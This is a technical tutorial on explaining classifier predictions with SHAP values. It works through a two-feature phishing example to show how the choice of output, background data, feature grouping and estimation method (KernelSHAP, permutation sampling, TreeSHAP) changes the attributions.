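# Explaining a classifier's predictions with SHAP, and where the attributions differ from the features the classifier uses

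## What a SHAP value is and what it means for a classifier to use a feature

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the input features, giving each feature a positive or negative number called its SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to split the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

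People often compute SHAP values to find out which features a classifier uses. Whether the values show this depends on what "use" means, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires first defining a SHAP value.

### Scores and log-odds

A classifier is a function that maps the features of a case to a number for each possible class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use numbers from 0 to 1. The classifier score is the number the classifier outputs before a class is chosen. With two classes, a single score is enough, and it is often the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class being scored. Log-odds of s correspond to a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half.

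Probability and log-odds carry the same information but space it differently. A step from 0 to 1 in log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 1 to 2 raises it only from 0.73 to 0.88. Log-odds are useful because feature contributions sometimes add up on that scale. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, so taking logarithms turns its equation into a sum with one term per feature value. They apply it to a Titanic passenger, an adult woman travelling third class. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and the model predicted 67% for her. Her sex raised the prediction, her ticket class lowered it, and her age lowered it slightly. SHAP aims to produce a similar sum for classifiers whose equations don't separate into one term per feature.

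A small phishing classifier shows where the difficulty lies. It has two yes/no features: a = 1 if the sender is unknown to the recipient, and b = 1 if the email contains a link. Its score, in log-odds of phishing, is

$$f(a,b) = -1 + a + 2ab.$$

Half of all emails come from unknown senders, half contain a link, and the two features are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of emails.

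| Unknown sender (a) | Link (b) | Score | Probability of phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The term 2ab is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of the other. A link adds 2 to the score if the sender is unknown and nothing if the sender is known. The formula does not directly determine how much of the score in the last row belongs to the sender and how much to the link, because the 2 units from the product require both features.

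### Shapley's division

In Shapley's setting, several players earn a payout together and have to share it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the classifier's score for one input x minus an average score. A coalition S is a subset of the features, which SHAP treats as known while treating the rest as missing. The value function v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. It equals the base value v(∅) when no features are known and the score f(x) when all of them are, so the payout to share is f(x) − v(∅).

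Adding feature i to a coalition S changes the expected score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. That change usually depends on which features S already holds, so Shapley's solution is to average it over all coalitions. If N is the set of features and d their number, the SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

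The fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are revealed one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). With two features, i can join either the empty coalition or the one containing the other feature, and each has weight 1/2. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value the same way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

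Shapley values average over all coalitions because hiding one feature at a time can miss features that affect the score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression (1 OR 1). If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so two earlier methods that perturbed one feature at a time would wrongly find both values irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Shapley's average avoids this because it includes the coalition in which neither value is known. The expected result there is 3/4, since three of the four possible pairs give 1, and learning either value raises it to 1. Each value contributes 1/4 when it is learned first and 0 when it is learned second, so each receives 1/8.

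Statisticians used Shapley's formula to rate the inputs of linear regressions before Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to classifiers. The regression method required training a new model on every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier version also retrained the classifier, but in 2010 they replaced the retraining with an average over possible values of the features left out. Lundberg and Lee continued this work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), using the name "expectation Shapley values". In a 2017 paper, they introduced the name SHAP and argued that six existing methods, some with no apparent link to game theory, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. One of the six, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input.

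### Two ways to treat a feature as missing

The Shapley formula doesn't specify a value function, so we have to define one for the classifier. Unlike a player in a game, a feature usually can't be left out, because most classifiers need a value for every feature to return a score. To compute v(S), we therefore fill in plausible values for the features outside S, run the classifier, and average the scores over many such fillings. There are two common ways to choose the values.

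Interventional SHAP, which many authors call marginal, keeps the known values and draws the missing ones without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here x_S stands for the input's values on the features in S, and X with the barred S for random values of all the others. In practice, those random values come from background data, a set of rows that represent ordinary cases. For each background row, the method replaces the values of the features in S with those from the input and records the score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that this breaks the dependence between known and missing features but preserves the dependence among the missing ones, since their values come from the same row. Another variant draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the dependence among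 them. Analysts in a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest, although it produces the least realistic data.

Conditional SHAP, also called observational, fills in the missing features as they are distributed among cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

When the coalition contains only a = 1, the average is now over emails from unknown senders, so it reflects how often those emails contain links.

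When the features are independent, the two value functions are equal, because knowing some features doesn't change the distribution of the rest. When the features depend on one another, the two functions generally differ, and so do the SHAP values. Interventional filling can then produce off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that the data would never contain. In Sarpong and Commey's example, two features are always equal, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet interventional SHAP uses the classifier's scores for both. Or suppose a company's mail server strips the links from all mail from unknown senders. A background row from a known sender may have b = 1, and combining that value with a = 1 creates an email that nobody in the company has received. The classifier still returns a score for it, but had no training examples from which to learn what that score should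 be.

Conditional SHAP stays with combinations that do occur, and pays for this with a harder estimation problem, since one now has to model how the features depend on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counts both costs as serious, and researchers still dispute which value function to prefer. Lundberg and Lee's paper of 2017 contains the seed of both. It defines SHAP values by the conditional expectation and then, to make the computation easier, assumes independent features, which turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. The bare words "SHAP value" therefore leave open which of the two quantities somebody has computed. (The word "interventional" can also mislead. The intervention is on the numbers that go into the classifier, and says nothing about what would happen if a sender really left out a link.)

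### The phishing email by hand

The phishing classifier's features are independent, so the same calculation works for both value functions. For the email with a = b = 1 and a score of 2, there are four coalitions.

With nothing known, the expected score is the mean of −1, −1, 0 and 2, which is 0; this is the base value. If only the sender is known, then a = 1 and b is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the score is 0 or 2 and its expectation is 1. If only the link is known, then b = 1 and the score is −1 or 2, which gives 0.5. With both features known the score is 2. Two features can become known in two orders:

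| Order | Contribution of the sender (a) | Contribution of the link (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Link first | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The unknown sender gets 1.25 and the link 0.75. Together they make 2, the whole distance from the base value to the score.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that a second way of calculating the values always gives the same result, and it shows more clearly how interactions are treated. It starts with what each feature adds to the base value when it is known alone, which is 1 for the sender and 0.5 for the link. That accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both features are known, and they share it equally, 0.25 each. This shared amount is smaller than the 2 that the interaction term contributes to this email's score because the averages already contain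 part of that term. Someone who knows only that the sender is unknown still expects a link half of the time, and the expected score of 1 includes that expectation.

### What the division guarantees

Lundberg and Lee rest the case for SHAP on three properties.

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the SHAP values of all features add up to the classifier's score for the input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input receives an attribution of zero.
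- **Consistency:** if a classifier changes so that a feature's marginal contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's SHAP value does not fall.

Missingness is the property readers are most likely to misunderstand, because a feature with the value 0 is not missing. An email without a link has b = 0, which is still information about the email. For an email with no link from an unknown sender, the same calculation as before gives the sender 0.75 and the absent link −0.75, which cancel to a score of 0.

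Once the value function is fixed, the Shapley formula is the only one that has all three properties and is also symmetric, meaning that two features with the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee's theorem leaves out symmetry, which makes its claim slightly too strong. The older result it builds on, by the economist Peyton Young, requires symmetry, and Lundberg and Lee listed it as a separate condition in 2016 but dropped it as redundant a year later. It is not redundant, because a rule that reveals the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution at that point also has the three properties: the contributions add up to the right total, a feature never loses credit when its contributions grow, and missing features get nothing. With the sender first, this rule gives the phishing email's two features 1 each,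 where Shapley's formula gives 1.25 and 0.75. Applied to (1 OR 1), it gives the first value the whole quarter and the second nothing, although their marginal contributions are the same. Symmetry excludes such rules. The omission does not affect SHAP values themselves, which are symmetric by construction.

Another of Shapley's original axioms assigns a SHAP value of zero to any feature whose marginal contribution is zero for every coalition. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature can also have a SHAP value of zero if it raises the expected score in some coalitions and lowers it in others, because these contributions can average to zero.

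Lundberg and Lee also compared the division with human judgement in two small studies. In one, 52 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk divided money among three men, who had earned it according to the best score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The first man got 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so together they earned $5. Shapley's formula gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In the other study, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. This is decent evidence that the division seems reasonable to people when they understand the whole rule behind the outcome, but it is not evidence about classifiers whose rule nobody can understand in full, which are the ones people want explained.

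The properties hold for both interventional and conditional value functions, so they also don't determine which one to use. They only determine how to divide a set of coalition values among the features.

### Three senses of "using a feature"

Someone who asks whether the phishing classifier uses links might be asking about the classifier as a function. A classifier has a functional dependence on a feature if changing that feature can change the score while all other features stay fixed. Raskutti and colleagues define the absence of such dependence to mean that, for every possible input x, the score f(x) equals some function g of the other features alone. They measure dependence by the largest difference in score between two inputs that differ only in that feature. In the phishing classifier this is 3 for the sender (from −1 to 2, when there is a link) and 2 for the link (from 0 to 2, when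 the sender is unknown). So the classifier depends on links, even though adding or removing a link doesn't change the score of an email from a known sender. Because dependence can vary between inputs in this way, Raskutti and colleagues also define local versions, which concern only the neighbourhood of a single input. All these definitions can be checked from the classifier's formula alone, regardless of how often each kind of email occurs.

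A second person may want to know whether links help the classifier get its answers right. Answering this requires a dataset with true labels and a loss, which measures how bad the errors are. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, see a consensus that importance should relate to predictive power, and start from an earlier definition in which a feature is important if its absence degrades performance. To measure the effect of absence, Raskutti and colleagues compare the lowest loss that any predictor of a given type can reach with and without the feature, which in practice means training a second classifier. Another method keeps the same classifier and shuffles the feature's values among the rows. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, stresses that each one captures reliance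 under one particular scheme, such as shuffling, resampling or refitting. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes a related distinction between a feature's role in the population and its contribution to one fitted predictor. The phishing classifier's formula and the frequencies of senders and links are not enough to decide whether links improve its accuracy, because we have not yet specified which emails really are phishing.

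Finally, an engineer may mean the mechanism, the computation inside the classifier that produces the score. The phishing score could come from a decision tree, which runs a series of yes/no tests. The tree might first test whether the sender is unknown. If the sender is known, it outputs −1. Otherwise, it tests for a link and outputs 0 or 2. An engineer asking about the mechanism wants to know which tests the program ran on this email and in what order or, in a neural network, which weights and activations carried the information that there was a link. SHAP values depend only on the classifier's scores, so two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions even if their internal computations differ. Sarpong and Commey list this property as implementation invariance.

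A classifier can use a feature in one of these senses and not in another, but Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which functional dependence and contribution to accuracy coincide. These conditions include that the classifier's output matches the true outcome exactly, that the other features do not determine the feature in question, and that the type of predictor is flexible enough to represent the true relationship. Few real classifiers meet the first condition. For example, two emails with identical recorded features may differ in whether they are phishing, and a classifier that receives only those features cannot classify both correctly.

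## Choosing the output, the background data and the feature groups

The values 1.25 and 0.75 for the phishing email depend on measuring the score in log-odds, using all email as the background, and treating each column as a separate player. Other choices give different values, and some reverse the ranking of the two features, so these choices have to be made before any computation.

### Log-odds, probability, decision or loss

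The SHAP library can explain the raw output, the probability or the loss of a classifier built from decision trees. The raw output depends on the type of model. For a two-class classifier trained with the XGBoost package, it is the log-odds. One can also explain the final yes/no decision, coded as 1 or 0. The table gives the results for the email with a = b = 1, assuming a mail filter blocks every email with log-odds of 1 or more.

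| Output | Base value | Sender | Link | Value for this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.480 | 0.258 | 0.143 | 0.881 |
| Decision to block | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Log loss, if the email is phishing | 0.86 | −0.52 | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| Log loss, if the email is harmless | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 2.13 |

To get the probability row, we convert the four scores to probabilities (0.269, 0.269, 0.5 and 0.881) before averaging. Converting the finished log-odds values does not work, because their base value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, whereas the average probability is 0.480. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example with a larger gap. If the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, they average 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

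Converting log-odds to probability also creates interactions between features. In a simpler classifier with the score 2a + 2b, a link adds 2 to the log-odds whether or not the sender is known. In probability, the link adds 0.38 if the sender is known (from 0.50 to 0.88) but 0.10 if the sender is unknown (from 0.88 to 0.98), because the curve flattens as it approaches 1. The link's effect on the probability therefore depends on the sender, although the score has no term that combines the two. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds for this reason.

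Attributing the log-odds has a drawback for anyone who acts on the prediction. A rise from −6 to −4 counts as much as one from 0 to 2, though it raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the choice of output changes the explanation. They simulated a million cases for a logistic model with two independent features, whose contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. When the average log-odds were 0, log-odds and probability gave SHAP values of opposite sign in 6% of cases and different top features in 4%. For log-odds and the yes/no decision, the figures were 22% and 7%. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, log-odds and probability almost never disagreed, because probability is nearly linear in log-odds over such a small range.

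If both features have exactly their average values, both SHAP values are zero in log-odds but positive in probability whenever the average log-odds are above 0. The probability curve flattens as log-odds rise above 0, so a very low feature value would lower the probability more than a very high one would raise it. Learning that a feature is average rules out both, which raises the expected probability.

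Kumar and Chandran advise matching the output to its use, so a bank would explain the probability if it estimates default rates and the decision if it accepts or rejects loans. That is sensible for the probability, but I'd be more careful with the decision.

The decision's SHAP values jump at the threshold, as Kumar and Chandran also show, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations. In the email example, the filter blocks an email only if both features are present, so the two features tie at 0.375 in the decision row of the table. That row doesn't show that an unknown sender raises the score even without a link.

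Explaining the loss requires the true label and shows how each feature affects the classifier's error. Both features reduce the error if the email is phishing and increase it if the email is harmless. The SHAP documentation recommends this option for breaking down a model's performance by feature. According to the same documentation, the library supports probability and log loss only with interventional SHAP.

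### Which class to explain

With two classes, explaining one instead of the other only reverses the signs of the SHAP values, because the log-odds of "harmless" are minus the log-odds of "phishing". With three or more classes, each class has its own score and its own SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey explain the raw score of one target class, before the classifier converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1.

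A raw score can mislead when read alone, because a feature can raise a class's score while lowering its probability. Suppose a classifier sorts email into phishing, advertising and ordinary mail, and gives all three a score of 0, so each has a probability of one third. If a link then adds 1 to the phishing score and 3 to the advertising score, the probability of phishing drops to 0.11. Probability is therefore the safer output for explaining why the classifier chose a class. To explain why it chose phishing rather than advertising, one can subtract each feature's SHAP value for advertising from its SHAP value for phishing, which shows how much the feature contributes to the difference between the two scores.

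### Background data and the comparison they set up

Sarpong and Commey put the role of the background into three words: "Compared to what?" The simplest background is a single row r, for which the value of a coalition S is one score and not an average:

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Let r be an email from a known sender without a link (a = 0, b = 0), which scores −1. Changing the sender first raises the score to 0, and adding the link then raises it to 2. Adding the link first leaves the score at −1, and changing the sender then raises it by 3. Averaged over the two orders, the attribution is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for the sender and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for the link. If r is instead an email from an unknown sender without a link (a = 1, b = 0), both emails have an unknown sender, so the link's attribution is the whole difference of 2 and the sender's is 0. Changing r therefore reverses the ranking of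 the two features, even though the classifier and the email being explained are the same.

| Background row | Base value | Sender | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The last row reproduces the values for the whole dataset. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that this always holds for interventional SHAP, because the values for a background are the average of the values for its single rows. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) gives a similar proof and contrasts this average with an earlier shortcut that used one artificial row containing the mean of every feature, which in the phishing data would mean a value of 0.5 for the link feature.

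The table also shows that different backgrounds can have the same base value. The whole dataset and the single row a = 1, b = 0 both give a base value of 0 for an output of 2, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

A whole-dataset background is suitable for explaining what makes a prediction unusual, and it gives every row the same base value, which helps when comparing many explanations. According to *RelShap* (2026), it makes little difference whether the rows come from the training set or from all available data if the two have the same distribution. However, a skewed or manipulated background can distort the result badly, and a small one adds sampling error. The average prediction may still be an odd baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that there may be no case whose score equals the average, and no email in the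 example has a phishing probability of 0.480.

Averaging over very different rows can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had the largest attribution in over 60% of the single-row comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because its positive and negative values mostly cancelled. They recommend looking at the spread of the single-row values, or clustering them, before relying on the mean.

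In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object more generally to using the whole dataset as the background, because the values then depend on how the classifier behaves far from the input. They vary the missing features only slightly around the input and measure how much knowing each feature reduces the variance of the output. This describes the classifier's behaviour near the input well, but the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. Because they measure changes in variance, they also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

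Someone refused a loan usually wants to be compared only with the people the bank accepted. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts loan defaults, for a high-income borrower whom the model scored at 0.28. Compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. Those first three features had looked irrelevant partly because many rows in the first background were rejected applications.

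For the phishing email, a comparable background is mail from known senders, all of which the filter delivers. Averaging the first two rows of the table gives the sender an attribution of 2.5 and the link 0.5. One could instead use mail whose true label is harmless. The first background is right for explaining why the filter treated this email differently from known senders' mail, and the second for explaining what sets its score apart from the scores of harmless mail, including any that the filter blocked by mistake.

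Choosing accepted applicants as the background data still leaves open which accepted applicants to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a classifier on them and explained its refusals by comparison with applicants who had only just passed. When they replaced a random sample of these applicants with the ones most similar to the refused person, the leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained classifier with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. In one example, chosen because the change was unusually large, the refused applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the random sample, the leading reason was late payment. The most similar applicants had all paid late too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, and the leading reason compared with them was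 credit use.

In its *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepts comparisons with either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants, so US regulation does not settle which group lenders should use. The Bureau describes these comparisons as ways to select reasons from a credit score and does not mention SHAP.

For a person who wants to know what to change, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes a background of counterfactual points, which are inputs that receive the other outcome. If the background is the training set instead, a feature may appear to protect an applicant from rejection because its value is better than average, even if accepted applicants have even better values. A single row is the right background when there is one specific comparison to make, such as with the same customer's record from a month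 ago. A row of zeros is a poor default unless zero is a meaningful value for every feature.

### Columns that belong together

The units that people want explained often span several of the classifier's columns. One-hot encoding, for example, turns a country variable into one 0/1 column per country, with a 1 in exactly one of them. If each column is a separate player, SHAP can combine a French customer with a Spanish background row and produce a customer from both countries, or from neither. Grouping the columns makes them one player, so they always change together.

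Adding up the values of separate columns can give a different number from treating them as one group. Suppose the phishing data has two link columns, "contains a link" and an engineered column for "number of links above zero", which always agree in real email. Suppose also that the classifier adds its 2 units for an unknown sender with a link only if both columns are 1. With the row of zeros as background, grouping the two link columns gives the sender 2 and the link 1, as before. If the sender column and the two link columns are separate players, they share the 2 units equally, two thirds each. The values of the link columns then add up to 1.33, and the sender's value falls to 1.67.

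If the classifier instead requires only one of the two link columns to be 1, their attributions add up to 0.67 and the sender's rises to 2.33. All these classifiers give every real email the same score. They differ only on impossible emails that contain a link and also have no links, which enter the calculation because the two columns are treated as separate players.

For interventional SHAP, the values of a group's columns add up to the value the group would get as a single feature if no interaction joins two or more of those columns with a feature outside the group. A logistic regression without interaction terms meets this condition in log-odds, but generally not in probability, because the sigmoid creates interactions between all the features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls summing one-hot columns a "common misconception". It recommends the Owen value,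 which divides the total attribution among groups and then divides each group's value among its columns, so the columns add up to the group's value. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that treating the encoded columns as one player recovers the value of the original variable.

Seldon, a software company, documents an option in its explanation library that sums the SHAP values of each categorical variable's encoded columns. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats the columns as one player, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) extends a fast algorithm for decision trees to do the same.

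Engineered features need to be grouped when one column can be calculated from others. Sudjianto and Burakov grouped credit limit, balance and utilization, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. Grouping loses detail, however. A large value for the group does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, which a refused applicant may want to know.

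### Words and tokens

A text classifier receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the analyst has to choose which units to treat as players and what replaces a missing one. Separate tokens match the classifier's input most closely, but a piece of a word means little to a reader, and grouping the pieces into words solves this. Phrases or sentences are better units when the meaning depends on a combination of words, as in "not urgent", but the attributions then no longer show which word mattered.

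Missing words have no obvious background value. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies Shapley values to the prompts of language models that simulate people's choices, compares several replacements. Random tokens from the model's vocabulary do not represent any population of natural questions. Replacing words with empty text measures what they add, but can also remove the spacing around them, so part of the attribution may belong to the formatting. Sampling plausible words that fit the remaining ones would keep the text natural, but was too hard to compute in that setting, and a word can receive attribution because it predicts other words that the model uses.

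For a phishing classifier, replacing a whole sentence may be more useful than deleting its words one at a time. Treating "verify your account today" as one feature group and replacing it with "your account statement is ready" shows how much the demand contributes compared with an ordinary notice. Deleting single words would test the classifier on fragments such as "verify account today", which few senders would write.

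## Computing SHAP values and judging their error

The output, the background data and the players determine a prediction's SHAP values. Calculating them exactly can take too long, so software often estimates them, and two runs on the same email can then give different values. The size of the error depends on the method and on how many coalitions and background rows it uses.

### The cost of an exact calculation

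Each feature is either inside a coalition or outside it, so d features form 2^d coalitions, and Shapley's formula uses the value of every one. The phishing classifier has four. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion. Each value is an average over background rows, so with 100 rows the classifier has to score 100 filled-in inputs per coalition.

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in computation for every value function. With about ten features, one can usually evaluate all the coalitions. With many more, one needs either a sample of coalitions or a classifier whose structure allows a faster method.

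### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate follows from reading Shapley's formula as an average over random orders. Draw a random order of the features, start with none of them known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much the expected score changes at each step. After R such orders, the estimate for feature i is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl[v(S_r \cup \{i\}) - v(S_r)\bigr],$$

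where S with the index r is the set of features that came before i in order r. The steps of each order lead from the base value to the classifier's score, so the estimates always add up to the right total. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that following whole orders takes half as many coalition values as estimating each feature separately, because the end of one step is the start of the next. Separate estimates can instead concentrate the samples on the features whose contributions vary most.

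Following every order with its reverse improves the estimate. The phishing email's two possible orders form such a pair, so their average is exact. With more features, a pair is still exact if no interaction involves more than two of them. In each order, the credit for an interaction goes to whichever of its features comes last. Two interacting features each come last once, so they split the credit equally. With three, the first and last features split it, and the middle one gets no share until other orders are included in the average.

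### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, obtains all the values from one regression. It approximates the value of each coalition by the base value plus one number for every feature in the coalition. Lundberg and Lee show that the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error are the SHAP values if a coalition of s features out of d has the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

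(They write M where this formula has d.) The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the regression must fit both exactly. The intercept must therefore equal v(∅), and the SHAP values must add up to f(x) − v(∅).

In the phishing example, the two remaining coalitions each have weight 1/2. Fitting both perfectly would make the attributions sum to 0.5 less than the constraint requires. Least squares splits this shortfall evenly between the sender and the link, as the earlier hand calculation did.

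With more features, KernelSHAP works from a sample:

1. Draw coalitions with probability proportional to their weight.
2. Compute each coalition's value by filling in the missing features from the background rows.
3. Fit the regression to these values under the two constraints.

The weights favour very small and very large coalitions, which show what a feature adds when almost none or almost all of the other features are present. With ten features, 39% of the draws fall on the 20 of 1,022 coalitions that contain either one feature or nine.

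In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) measured the error of this procedure by running it 250 times on an income prediction from census data. Almost all of the error was random variation rather than systematic bias. They also built a provably unbiased version, but on four datasets it needed at least 23 times as many samples for the same accuracy. A more useful change was to pair every sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. This cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 9 on average, and by 2.5 to 14 on individual datasets.

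The variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Covert and Lee divide the largest standard deviation of any estimate by the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values, and stop sampling when this ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.01. If the ratio is 0.04 after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 0.01 will take about 16,000 in total.

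This rule works better for charting the whole explanation than for ranking features. If the SHAP values run from −0.5 to 1.5, it allows a standard deviation of 0.02, which is too large to reliably rank two features with values of 0.30 and 0.31. Checking that the values add up to the prediction doesn't help either, because the constraint makes them add up however poor the individual estimates are.

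### Choosing between the sampling methods

*Shapley Values* (2025) compares the paired versions of permutation sampling and KernelSHAP on an example with ten features. Permutation sampling had a clearly smaller error for the same number of samples, but each sample required 20 coalition values, compared with two for KernelSHAP. The comparison therefore favours KernelSHAP when the classifier is slow, which is usually when computing time matters.

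Newer methods mostly improve the choice of coalitions or the regression. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which pairs coalitions and never draws the same one twice. Repeats waste draws when there are few features, because a sampler that allows them can make 2^d draws and still miss some of the 2^d coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. It also cites a 2025 benchmark that places Leverage SHAP, KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and a tree-based regression method among the most accurate estimators.

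Such comparisons need exact SHAP values, which nobody had for neural networks with many features. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes them for some of these networks, using the mean of the data as a single background row. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the tree-based method's accuracy varied widely between datasets. I'd therefore use Leverage SHAP where an implementation is available and KernelSHAP with paired coalitions otherwise, since neither depends on a second model fitting well.

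### TreeSHAP with background data

SHAP values for a decision tree can be computed without going through every coalition. A tree sends each input to one leaf, which holds a score c. For an input x and a background row r, each coalition defines a mixture that takes the features in the coalition from x and the rest from r. The mixture reaches a given leaf only if its value for every feature tested on the path passes the tests on that feature. If only x's value for a feature passes, the feature must be in the coalition, and if only r's value passes, it must be left out. If both pass, the feature can be in or out. If neither passes, no mixture can reach the leaf.

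Suppose k features must be in and m must be out. As features become known in a random order, the leaf's score enters when the last of the k arrives, provided that none of the m has arrived yet, and it leaves when the first of the m arrives. Counting the orders gives

$$c\,\frac{(k-1)!\,m!}{(k+m)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{k!\,(m-1)!}{(k+m)!}$$

for each feature that must be in and each feature that must be out, respectively.

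The phishing tree has three leaves: −1 for known senders, 0 for unknown senders without a link and 2 for unknown senders with one. Here the background row is an email without a link from a known sender. The leaf with −1 requires the sender feature to be out, so the sender receives −(−1) = 1. The leaf with 2 requires both features to be in, so each receives 2 × 1/2 = 1. The leaf with 0 adds nothing. The sender totals 2 and the link 1, as in the earlier table of single background rows.

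TreeSHAP repeats this for every leaf, tree and background row, so its running time grows with the number of leaves, whereas that of a full calculation grows with 2^d. The result is exact interventional SHAP for the rows supplied. If those rows are a sample from a larger population, the SHAP values still have sampling error, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of rows.

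The phishing email shows how large this error can be. Over the four equally common background rows, the sender's value minus the link's is 1, 3, −2 or 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. With a random background of 100 rows, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.18, and the ranking almost never reverses. With 10 rows, the standard error is 0.57, and the link ranks above the sender in about one background in six.

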